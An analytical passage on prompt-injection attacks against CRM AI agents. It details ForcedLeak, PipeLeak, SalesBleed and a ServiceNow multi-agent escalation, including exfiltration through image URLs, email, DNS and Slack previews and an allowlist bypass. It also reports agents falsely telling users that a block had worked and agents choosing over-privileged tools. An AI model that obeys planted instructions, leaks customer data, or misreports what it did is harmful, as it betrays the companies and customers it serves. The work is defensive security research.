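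An attacker may also hijack several agents with one planted record. Under private sharing, only the record's owner, the owner's managers and a few others can open it, but under public read access, any of the 400 salespeople might ask an agent about it. Two hijacked agents that divided the work could then read all 200,000 contacts open to them in about 42 minutes, while under private sharing the agents of two ordinary salespeople would reach 1,000 contacts in total.

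Private sharing protects the company less when the victim is senior. A manager with ten salespeople below her can reach their 5,000 contacts through the role hierarchy, and an employee with View All Records can reach all 200,000. An attacker who gets a support case escalated therefore has a better chance of stealing many records.

### Slow reading as protection

In the invented company, open sharing seemed safer than it was because people read slowly. A person opening one record after another would have needed 208 eight-hour days to read all the contacts. A company that compared the two settings with such a person in mind would have seen the benefits of openness and almost none of the risk.

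Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work on security at Alphabet, make a similar argument about Google in *Beyond Zero*. They write that its earlier access model assumed human users acting at human speed, and that these assumptions are no longer sufficient because agents read data much faster and often receive their users' full, excessive permissions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also finds that access systems built for people do not fully account for agents' scale and speed. Both works base their claims on how agents operate, and neither measures thefts from CRM platforms.

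*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) goes further, but it overlooks report exports when it claims that agents can take data at speeds that human insiders "cannot match". A salesperson with export permission can list every contact she can read and download the file, perhaps within minutes. Her reading rate then hardly matters, and the formula reduces to R. She can take 500 contacts under private sharing and 200,000 under public read access, which is more than the agent takes in its hour.

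The objection is right about speed. Any company that let its staff export reports already risked losing all the data that open sharing exposed. But stealing data through an export takes a dishonest employee or a criminal with an employee's login. With an agent, an outsider can cause the same loss by putting an injection in a web form, once an employee asks the agent an ordinary question. The agent therefore widens the group who can cause the loss from 400 people the company has hired to anyone who can write to the company.

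Speed matters more for companies that have restricted exports. Valente and Zalewski suggest requiring a manager's approval for bulk exports. An agent that reads 200 records at a time never makes a bulk export, but it can read every contact in a thousand queries. The restriction works only if the company also counts the total number of records the agent reads across small queries.

### Whether a real platform would allow it

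Salesforce's general limits would barely slow the agent in the example. Salesforce (2025) allows 2,000 rows per query request, ten times the figure used above, so 100 requests could return all 200,000 contacts. A company on its Enterprise Edition may make 100,000 calls a day plus 1,000 for each full user licence, which comes to 500,000 with 400 salespeople. Unified.to's (2026) guide to connecting software to Salesforce describes the same allowance. The agent's 720 queries an hour come to 17,280 a day, about 3.5% of the 500,000 calls allowed.

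Salesforce sets these limits to keep its shared servers running well, and counts daily calls across the whole company rather than per user. One hijacked agent could therefore make far more calls than an employee normally would without reaching the limit.

Requests to the language model have a separate limit. Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex* gives a standard rate of 2,000 requests a minute for each company, though the rate can vary by model. An agent that needs one request per query would use 12.

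The agent's tools can be a tighter constraint. In the Salesforce community forum post *How Can We Modify or Create Our Own QueryRecords Action To Return*, DeVeaux asks how to get past what appears to be a 50-record cap on the standard action for looking up records. At 50 records per query, the agent would read 36,000 contacts in an hour under public read access and would still read all 500 under private sharing. A reply suggests building a custom action, but warns that large results can exceed the amount of text the model can handle at once. Administrators can also turn their own queries into agent actions, as Salesforce's *Create Actions from Named Query API* explains, so v depends heavily on how the action is designed.

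Sending the data out may be slower than reading it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model has to write each stolen record into an email, a record takes 300 tokens, and the model produces 100 tokens a second. The agent can then send 1,200 records an hour, so open sharing raises the loss from 500 records to 1,200, a much smaller difference than in the table. If the agent copies only email addresses, at ten tokens each, it can send 36,000 an hour. A tool that attaches search results directly to an email would remove this limit.

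URL length also limits how much data each image request can carry. Salesforce recommends that public-facing services keep URLs to 2,000 characters. At 25 characters per email address, one request could carry about 80 addresses, and sending 10,000 would take 125 requests. The figure of 144,000 is therefore a ceiling for an agent whose tools return many records and which can send out large amounts of data. A company can find its own figure by testing the actions it has installed.

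### Damage from changing records

Harmful edits and deletions need no exit channel, so for them the formula loses its third term:

*records changed* = min(W, w × t)

W is the number of records the agent may edit, and w is the number it changes per hour. If a company blocks every route out for data, the agent can't leak any records, but it can still make just as many harmful changes.

Companies can share records for reading without also sharing them for editing. If each salesperson in the example owns 500 contacts, Public Read Only lets an ordinary salesperson read all 200,000 but edit only her own. Public Read/Write lets her edit all of them. Colleagues who need to see one another's customers can do so under either setting. Salesforce allows up to 200 changed records in a single update call, so an agent with an action that makes 720 such calls in an hour could alter 144,000 contacts under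 Public Read/Write, but only 500 under Public Read Only.

Counting records understates some of this damage, because one changed bank account can cost more than a thousand altered phone numbers. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested such a change on a simulated merchant using LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. A scripted model response requested that the merchant's payout account be replaced with an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. Its default settings checked that the tool existed and that the request had the right format, but not whether the merchant had approved the new account.

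The script shows what happens after an agent is hijacked, but it doesn't measure how often models follow injected instructions. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models that used injections written to look like part of the task. The twelve low-cost models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the fifteen flagship models. The rate for low-cost models matters because companies can save money by using them for large volumes of routine requests.

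Unlike LangChain, a CRM platform would at least check whether the user may edit the customer's record. But that check passes if the user works in billing and edits bank details every day. The platform needs a separate rule about the new value, such as requiring a second person to confirm any change of bank account.

Speed limits help with bulk edits but do little against a single damaging action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes letting machines act at full speed only where the organisation can reverse the action in a tolerable time. A company with good backups can restore 500 altered contacts, but it may be unable to recover a refund from an attacker's account and cannot recall a stolen customer list.

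Write access can also give the attacker a way to get data out. Suppose the attacker is a registered customer who can follow his own support case on the company's portal. He plants instructions for the agent to copy other customers' details into a comment on that case. If the portal displays the comment, he can read the details even if the agent cannot send email or load images.

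## Demonstrated attacks on CRM agents

Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies each published an attack that extracted customer data from Salesforce through its own AI agents: ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed. In each attack, the attacker submitted text through a public lead form, and the text stayed in the CRM until an employee asked an agent to handle the new lead.

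### ForcedLeak

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. This is the attack Willison described, in which an image on a salesperson's screen sends other people's email addresses to the attacker's server. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum repost of Noma's full report.

The researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", which showed that it wasn't limited to questions about sales. They then entered their instructions through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that turns entries on a company's website into lead records. The fields for names, company and email address hold 40 or 80 characters, but the description box holds 42,000, or about 7,000 words.

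Noma's researchers put instructions in a sales lead, disguised as a customer's numbered questions. The list asked how many leads the company had, included a question about colours, and then asked for the leads' email addresses and for an image whose web address contained them. An employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the questions in it and draft an email with the results. The agent looked up the email addresses and put the image in its answer. The employee's browser then requested the image from Noma's server, which logged the email addresses.

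Noma calls the employee's request realistic, and sales staff do answer enquiries this way. But the request told the agent to answer whatever the lead asked, so the agent could follow the planted text without departing far from the employee's instructions. The attack might have failed if the employee had asked for a one-line summary instead. Noma presents the wording as its final, optimised version and doesn't report how many others it tried.

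Browsers load images on a Salesforce page only from sites on an approved list, called a Content Security Policy. One domain on the list had expired, so Noma bought it for $5 and used it to get the addresses out. Noma writes that the theft would have been impossible without that domain. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls the bug a classic of its kind. Zenity, the security company that later found SalesBleed, compares the bug with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which the image request went through a Microsoft domain that the browser already trusted.

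Salesforce took back the expired domain. On 8 September 2025, 42 days after Noma's report, it also began enforcing a list of approved web addresses called Trusted URLs, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* includes a press statement from Salesforce saying that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted URLs. Dataconomy misprints this as "trusted URLs".

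Both changes act on the agent's output, so an agent could still read instructions in a lead, follow them and look up the other leads. The attack would fail only at the last step. Noma's Alon Tron similarly said in Dataconomy that the patches work but the underlying problem remains. The changes also leave any planted leads in the database, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for text that looks like instructions.

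Noma took only email addresses, but its report lists much more that an attacker might get, including sales pipelines, internal communications and years of customer history. How much of that an attacker could get depends on the agent's tools and on the running user, whom Noma doesn't name.

The Hacker News (2025) repeats Noma's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and its statement that the flaw affected every organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead. The score uses CVSS, a standard scale that rates how serious a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. Even at a company with both products, the attack worked only if an agent could search leads and an employee asked it about the planted lead.

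A month before Noma's publication, Zenity showed at the Black Hat security conference that attackers could also plant instructions in Salesforce through support cases, an attack it called Prompt Mines. Anyone could create a case without logging in, by filling in a web form or sending an email. When an employee's question led Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, to read such a case, the instructions could make Einstein corrupt or alter records. Trusted URLs would not prevent this, because the damage stays inside the CRM.

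### PipeLeak and the dispute over confirmation

Capsule Security published the PipeLeak attack on 15 April 2026. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes the steps. An attacker again types instructions into a public lead form, and an employee later asks the agent to review or process the lead. The agent then retrieves lead records with a function named "GetLeadsInformation" and emails them to the attacker.

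Email was a better way to send data out than the image used in ForcedLeak. The company had already given the agent an email tool for ordinary work, so the attacker did not need an expired domain. An email can also hold far more text than a web address. Capsule showed that an attacker could extract many lead records with one planted lead. CSO Online does not report how many records, who the running user was, or when Capsule told Salesforce.

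Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the exfiltration by email "configuration-specific". Companies can require a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out, which in Salesforce's view would have stopped the email. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

The strength of Capsule's reply depends on the job. If a company has its agent answer 300 new leads overnight and someone has to approve each email, that person must read 300 drafts in the morning, and the company loses much of the time it hoped to save. In Capsule's demonstration, however, an employee was at the keyboard and had just asked about one lead. She could have checked the email before it went out, and the unfamiliar recipient and long list of other people's details would have been fairly easy to spot.

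Capsule's objection to the default is stronger. An optional control protects only the companies that turn it on, and an administrator who has never heard of prompt injection has little reason to do so. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Security Risks* supports Capsule here, rating Agentforce's documented default configuration as meeting all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. However, Adversa also works in AI security, and it interprets "default" broadly. It counts Web-to-Lead as the source of untrusted text, but Noma had to enable that feature before testing ForcedLeak.

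Security Boulevard's *Capsule Security Emerges From Stealth to Secure AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) reports that the company launched in the same month, along with ClawGuard, free software that automatically assesses an agent's intent before each tool call. Capsule therefore has an interest in arguing that manual checks are impractical, but the argument about overnight work is still sound.

It is unclear what Salesforce changed in response to PipeLeak. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that both Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches. CSO Online describes a patch only from Microsoft, for a separate flaw that Capsule published the same day. The OECD entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, so CSO Online is the better source. The entry also calls the two findings "incidents", although Capsule's researchers carried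 out the attacks themselves. Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how often criminals attack agents will also count demonstrations.

### SalesBleed

Zenity reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 September. SalesBleed combined three flaws, including one in the Trusted URLs check that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak.

The entry point was again Web-to-Lead. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report, explains that the planted text took effect when an employee asked Agentforce to process a recent lead. The agent treated the instructions as part of its task, collected data from the leads and accounts tables, and put the data into the web address of an image. The Trusted URLs check should have removed that address, but it mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. When the image loaded,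 the browser contacted the attacker's server.

Zenity took company names, deal sizes and email addresses using the domain name system (DNS), according to Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. Computers consult DNS to find the server behind a web address. If the stolen text is part of the domain name, the lookup alone can deliver it to whoever runs that domain.

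The agent sometimes told the employee that security policy had blocked the content, although the request containing the data had already gone out. The employee would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked and have no reason to report anything.

Stolen data could also leave through Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. When a message contains a link, Slack fetches the linked page to show a preview. The agent only had to post a link containing the stolen data, and Slack's preview request sent the data to the attacker.

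The remaining flaw was that a standard action let the agent reply in Slack conversations without asking the employee first and without making clear who had prompted the message. An outsider could therefore use a web form to make the agent post phishing messages, which try to trick staff into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. Staff might trust these messages more than an email from a stranger because they came from a tool their employer had installed.

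Poireault writes that the attack needed no interaction from the victim. This is true in that nobody had to click a link, which is what security researchers mean by "zero-click", but somebody still had to ask the agent about the lead. That requirement is a weak safeguard because following up new leads is a salesperson's job. The planted record also stays in the database after a failed attempt, so the attacker gets another chance when a colleague asks about it.

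### Whose rights SalesBleed used

Accounts of SalesBleed differ on whether the agent inherited the user's permissions. Antipov writes that the agent could reach other records within the user's rights. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese news report, writes that it used legitimate rights granted to the agent itself. Antipov's account fits Salesforce's documentation, under which an agent that helps an employee runs as that employee. 三村 may be describing the same arrangement loosely, or Zenity's test agent may have had its own account.

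The difference affects the remedy, since restricting what salespeople can read helps only if the agent runs as one of them.

Zenity used its planted text to ask for company names and deal sizes, but says it could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach", as quoted by Poireault. The subagent is the part of the agent that handles general CRM tasks, and Query Records is its tool for looking up data. Zenity adds that in a typical deployment the tool can reach accounts, contacts and more.

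Zenity describes the blast radius only by type of record. The number of accounts or contacts it includes depends on the company's sharing model.

### Fixes at the exit

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025 | No date given | 1 June 2026 |
| Data taken in the test | Leads' email addresses | Lead records, in bulk | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses |
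| Exit channel | Image | Email | Image and Slack preview |
| Running user | Not named | Not named | Accounts differ |
| Reported change | Expired domain recovered; Trusted URLs enforced | Salesforce pointed to optional confirmation | Trusted URLs check repaired; Slack posts show who prompted them and need confirmation |

According to Poireault, Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs check on 18 August 2026, 78 days after Zenity's report. Antipov writes that Zenity confirmed the change to web addresses on 19 August, the change to names on Slack messages on 20 August, and the complete set of changes on 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default.

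In April, Salesforce had responded to Capsule that customers could choose to require confirmation. Five months later, it made confirmation the default for these Slack actions. Capsule had wanted a safer default, but it disliked relying on manual approval. Neither Antipov nor 三村 reports the same change for outgoing email, the route PipeLeak used.

Confirmation also doesn't stop the image attacks, because it applies only when the agent asks to carry out an action, such as posting a message. When an answer contains an image, the browser loads it while displaying the answer, so the employee has nothing to approve. Salesforce therefore needs both controls, and SalesBleed got past one of them less than nine months after Salesforce began enforcing it.

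None of the reported fixes reduced what an agent could read. Salesforce controls the code that displays images and can repair it for every customer at once. But customers choose their own sharing settings, and if Salesforce tightened them centrally, salespeople at thousands of companies would lose access to records they use every day. Salesforce also cannot make a language model reliably ignore instructions in a lead. Its quickest remedy is to block the route by which data leaves, but each customer's sharing settings still determine how much the next attacker can take.

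### Agents that use more powerful logins

In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Sharbat (2025) describes how Zenity extracted CRM data through an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Sharbat calls the result "full data exfiltration" in the article's title.

Here the CRM and the agent are separate systems, so the agent needs a login to reach the customer records. If an agent responds to outside messages with no employee signed in, it has to use a login that someone supplied in advance. An attacker who redirects the agent then has that login's permissions, as with any agent that runs on its builder's credentials.

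Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, also concerned Copilot Studio. The attacker typed instructions into the comments field of a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. The agent read them, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists, and emailed this data out. CSO Online reports that the agent sent the data even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. SharePoint is not a CRM, but companies keep much the same customer information there.

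Microsoft patched ShareLeak and rated it 7.5 out of 10, which is "high" on the CVSS scale. Security Boulevard's article about Capsule's launch calls the vulnerability "critical", but on that scale "critical" means a score of 9 or above.

The clearest demonstration of inherited permissions was on ServiceNow and used IT support tickets instead of sales records. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, created a user who could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's. When this user tried to read another person's ticket, the platform correctly refused.

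Costello then had the user submit a new ticket. Its description contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the text of the forbidden ticket into the new one before doing anything else, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself. An administrator later asked an agent whose job was to read and categorize tickets to work on the new ticket. That agent enlisted a second one, which could read, create and update records, and the second agent copied the text. The low-privileged user then opened his own ticket and read the text he had been refused.

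ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The permission checks also worked. According to AppOmni, these agents run by default with the rights of whoever started the interaction, and the administrator was allowed to read the forbidden ticket and edit the new one. The attacker used the administrator's rights to do something he was not permitted to do himself.

The stolen data left through the attacker's own ticket, so the theft needed no email, image or link, and a filter on outgoing web addresses would not have stopped it. A support case on a customer portal could be used the same way.

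Enlisting a second agent gave the attacker more tools, but no rights beyond the administrator's. A ticket-sorting agent that has no tool for editing records can still cause edits if it can pass the task to an agent that has one. The potential damage then depends on the tools of every agent it can call. A company that considers only the first agent's own tools may underestimate the risk of letting an administrator use it.

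Three default settings on ServiceNow allowed this: the standard language models supported the feature that lets agents find one another, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and newly published agents were visible to the rest of their team. AppOmni says administrators often don't realise that their agents are grouped. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to send out the contents of records.

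ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. In November 2025, Costello described the behaviour as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). Like Salesforce in its answer to Capsule, ServiceNow treated the danger as a matter of how the customer had set up the product, but ServiceNow's default settings were enough to create it.

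AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring a person to supervise any tool that edits records or sends email. It says these attacks succeed only when tools run unsupervised. It also recommends its own monitoring product, AgentGuard, which it launched for ServiceNow on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025).

### How far the demonstrations go

All four companies that demonstrated these attacks sell defences against them. Zenity's *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform*, for example, advertises monitoring for the agents that Zenity attacked. This is a poor reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because the affected vendors supported the findings when they would have preferred to refute them. Salesforce fixed the flaws that Noma and Zenity found, Microsoft patched ShareLeak, and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that AppOmni described.

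Commercial interest is a better reason for caution about the size of the threat. Noma writes that its $5 domain "could be worth millions", but its test collected the email addresses in a system it had set up itself. A researcher can also keep adjusting the planted text and the employee's request until they work, and publish the version that did. One success proves that a flaw exists, but the published accounts give no success rates, so a company can't know from them whether the same text would work on one lead in two or one in a thousand. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had exploited SalesBleed.

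None of the accounts describes a test that compared how many records the same attack obtained under private and open sharing defaults. The claim that loose sharing increases the loss is therefore an inference from how the platforms check permissions. The inference is strong for an agent that runs as the employee, because the platform itself decides which records to return.

The Noma and AppOmni tests may not have been able to show whether loose data sharing increases the damage. An administrator had to enable Web-to-Lead in Noma's test system. If the same person then played the employee, the agent probably had an administrator's access to every lead, and a private sharing default would have made no difference. AppOmni deliberately used an administrator as the victim. It compared the attacker's rights with the victim's, but did not compare an administrator's rights with those of an ordinary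 employee.

A researcher could test the effect of sharing settings directly by filling a Salesforce test system with 1,000 leads, assigning ten of them to an ordinary salesperson, and planting instructions in one of the ten. The salesperson would make the same request several times under each of two default settings, Private and Public Read Only. If the agent is held to her permissions and no other rule gives her access, it should find at most ten leads in the private runs and up to 1,000 in the open ones. More than ten in the private runs would point to an action that skips her permissions. Far fewer than 1,000 in the open runs would suggest that the agent's tools or the channel used to send data out limit the loss before the sharing settings do.

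## Experiments on whether agents protect customer data

A language model could in principle make up for loose permissions by refusing to share data that the platform would release. Salesforce researchers tested this in 2025, and the models refused almost none of the requests for confidential data.

### Asking an agent for other customers' data

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce test systems with invented data, one for a company that sells to other businesses (29,101 records) and one for a company that sells to consumers (54,569 records). For each system, they wrote 100 queries on each of 19 tasks, such as sending a support case to the right queue or spotting an invalid combination of products on a quote. The agents looked up records with Salesforce's query languages. Almost two-thirds of the CRM professionals who tried the systems rated them as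 realistic.

The best of the nine models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54% and 58% in the two systems when a request contained all the necessary details. When a simulated user gave the details gradually, the model's scores fell to 35% and 30%.

The confidentiality test added 240 queries per system. Some asked for another customer's email address or order, others for internal sales analysis or unpublished pricing rules. The agent was supposed to refuse every query, and a separate model judged whether it did. With ordinary instructions, four of the nine models refused none of the 240 single requests at the business-to-business company. Four others refused one each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused five.

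Huang and colleagues then added explicit instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. They also measured the effect on two customer-facing tasks, answering questions from help articles and working out which of several similar items a customer means. These are some of the results for single requests:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Task score before | Task score after |
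|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting confidentiality reduces task performance. Their figures for single requests support this only weakly, since two of the nine models lost more than a percentage point and two improved. The drop is clearer in longer conversations, where seven of the nine did worse and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 26.1% to 15.1%. Even the most cautious model failed to refuse more than a third of the requests.

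The setup in CRMArena-Pro resembles that of a service agent on a public website, where an instruction not to discuss other customers makes sense. The same instruction works poorly for a salesperson's agent, because salespeople are allowed to see other leads and often need to. That agent would have to determine whether a request for email addresses came from the salesperson or from the stranger who wrote the lead. CRMArena-Pro doesn't measure this ability because its data contains no planted instructions.

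### Newer models on CRM tasks

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), published by Salesforce researchers in December 2026, tested sixteen systems using newer models on 555 tasks. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5 second. The scores aren't comparable with the earlier 58% because the tasks are different and the grading covers the agent's actions as well as its answers. In one trial, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply and sequence of actions both passed, and only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 points instead of 155, revealed the mistake.

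The 165 tasks most relevant to customer data prohibit the agent from calling a certain tool, changing a certain record or using another person's identifier. Across all sixteen systems, agents broke a prohibition in 232 of 2,640 trials (8.8%), including attempts that the tool rejected.

The 91.2% compliance rate is far better than the near-total failure of 2025, although the two tests measure different things. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it declined, because it failed to do anything useful, or because it was never given the tool. In 644 of the trials, the agent kept to the prohibitions but failed the task. The compliance rate therefore probably overstates how good the models' judgement is. Even at that rate, agents broke the prohibitions about once in eleven trials, which is too often for a permission check.

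### How often planted instructions succeed

Tests of indirect prompt injection often follow the design of AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task, hide an instruction in the material it has to read, and check whether the agent carries out that instruction.

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, applies this to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor adapted its attacks from ones it had found in real use and tried them on 22 models. Other current figures come from the model developers. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Anthropic publishes results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based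 prompt injection* covers the card for Claude Opus 5, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat covers the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, office tasks (PromptArmor) | 2.4% | Marked "k=5" | Not specified |
| GPT-6 Astra, office tasks (PromptArmor) | 7.6% | Marked "k=5" | Not specified |
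| Claude Fable 5.2, office tasks (PromptArmor) | 10.0% | Marked "k=5" | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 5, office tasks (PromptArmor) | 10.0% | Marked "k=5" | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 5, general test (The Decoder) | 2.0% | 15 | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser (The Decoder) | 0% | 129 scenarios | Not specified |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's test (Cross) | 2.87% | Not specified | Not specified |
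| Claude Opus 4.6, coding (VentureBeat) | 0% | 200 | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8%, rising to 78.6% | 1, rising to 200 | Not specified |

The last column matters because developers can train a model against a fixed set of attacks, which lowers the attack success rate without showing how the model would handle new wordings. Anthropic did use an adaptive attacker in an earlier browser test, with 100 attempts in each environment. It reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with added safeguards. Both figures are shares of all attacks, so the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts in an environment succeeded could be much higher.

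"k=5" is also ambiguous. Each of PromptArmor's percentages matches a whole number of successes out of 210, which could mean 42 cases run five times each, or 210 cases in which the attacker had five tries. If the attacker had five tries per case, a single try would succeed less often than the percentages in the table.

Claude Opus 5 has scores of 0%, 2.0% and 10.0%, so a company can't take any one of them as the model's rate. Part of the gap may be chance. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were independent trials, a true rate of about 2.3% could still produce no successful attacks. The tests also use different attacks and tasks, and the companies behind them have different interests. PromptArmor advertises higher attack success rates than other benchmarks, while Anthropic wants its models to look safe. For a CRM, the 10% deserves more weight than the 0%, because handling a lead is more like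 reading a long file and acting on it than like browsing.

Safeguards around the model also make the comparison harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls the model its most robust so far on an outside injection test. But the company ran its injection tests with a filter, also used in its products, that can pass a request to an older model. A CRM vendor that uses the same model with different filters may get a different result.

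However, models have improved quickly. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% against the newer GPT-6 Astra. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Weaker models are still easy to attack, and 91.4% of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5.

These rates are the p in the earlier formula for the loss. For the invented company's hour-long breach with an unlimited exit channel (144,000 contacts under public read access, 500 under private sharing), the expected losses per attempt are:

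| Success rate | Public read access | Private sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,400 contacts | 50 contacts |
| 2% | 2,880 contacts | 10 contacts |

A more resistant model cuts the expected loss by a factor of five. Private sharing cuts it far more, even with the slower exit channel from the earlier example. But the more resistant model also protects managers and administrators, who keep wide access under private sharing.

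### Repeated attempts

In the earlier example, 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, gave about a 63% chance that at least one would work. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

Measured success rates rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The table compares the later results with those expected from independent attempts.

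| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The outcome of an attempt depends mostly on the model, the developer's instructions, the agent's tools and the employee's habits, which are the same for every attempt on the same target. If one wording fails because the agent can't display images, the next 99 that rely on an image will fail too.

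Suppose that each planted record works 10% of the time at one company in ten, and that the other nine are immune. The average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who plants 100 records at one randomly chosen company has about a 10% chance of success, instead of the 63% he would have if every company had the same 1% rate, because he almost certainly succeeds at a vulnerable company and never at an immune one. If he instead plants one record at each of 100 randomly chosen companies, his chance of succeeding at least once is about 63%. Repeated attempts therefore endanger CRM customers as a group more than the figure for any single company suggests.

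Attackers can improve their chances by adapting, although a stranger who fills in a web form learns little from a failure because he can't tell whether the agent ignored his lead or nobody opened it. But he can practise on his own test system until a wording works, much as the security companies did, and then send only that version. The first record he plants at a real company may then have a far better than 1% chance of working.

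The number of injection attempts also depends on employees, because a planted record counts as one attempt each time an employee's agent reads it.

### Agents that read more than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models to see whether agents use their excess access without an attacker prompting them. The researchers wrote 544 simulated jobs and gave the agent six tools for each. Every tool could do the job alone, but three had more power than the job required. In the paper's example, a user asks about a calendar, and the agent can choose a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open emails and files.

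The narrower tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, and it failed if it used a powerful tool before trying all the narrower ones. Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of jobs. The small open model Qwen3-8B failed in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%.

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five jobs, but did so in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. CRM queries often fail for routine reasons, such as a timeout or a badly formed request. An agent that responds by switching to a custom action in system mode could fetch records that the employee can't open.

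Yang and colleagues also report separate results for tools that expose more data than the job needs, the risk closest to reading too many customer records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose such tools in 1.0% of these jobs, GPT-5.2 in 10.1% and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 38.4%. Because these differences are so wide, a company's choice of model matters at least as much for this risk as it does for prompt injection.

*FORTIS* (2026), another test of excessive tool use, helps to explain this behaviour. It reports that models tend to choose tools that need fewer details filled in, even when they have the details. They also use a tool that covers everything when asked about several things, and pick a more powerful tool to get an optional feature. A salesperson who asks about three accounts might therefore trigger one search across all accounts instead of three lookups.

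Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeats the 544 jobs on eight models, adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description. This cut unnecessary choices of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the content of the labels. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones.

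None of these tests includes an attacker, and an agent's ordinary restraint may offer little protection once it reads planted text with instructions to use a particular tool. Restraint helps more before that point, because an agent that reads fewer records is less likely to encounter the planted text. If one lead in 1,000 contains an injection, a lookup of one random lead has a 0.1% chance of returning it, while a search that returns 200 leads has an 18% chance of including at least one. Loose sharing increases the risk because the search can then return leads that belong to any other salesperson.

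### Differences from a working CRM

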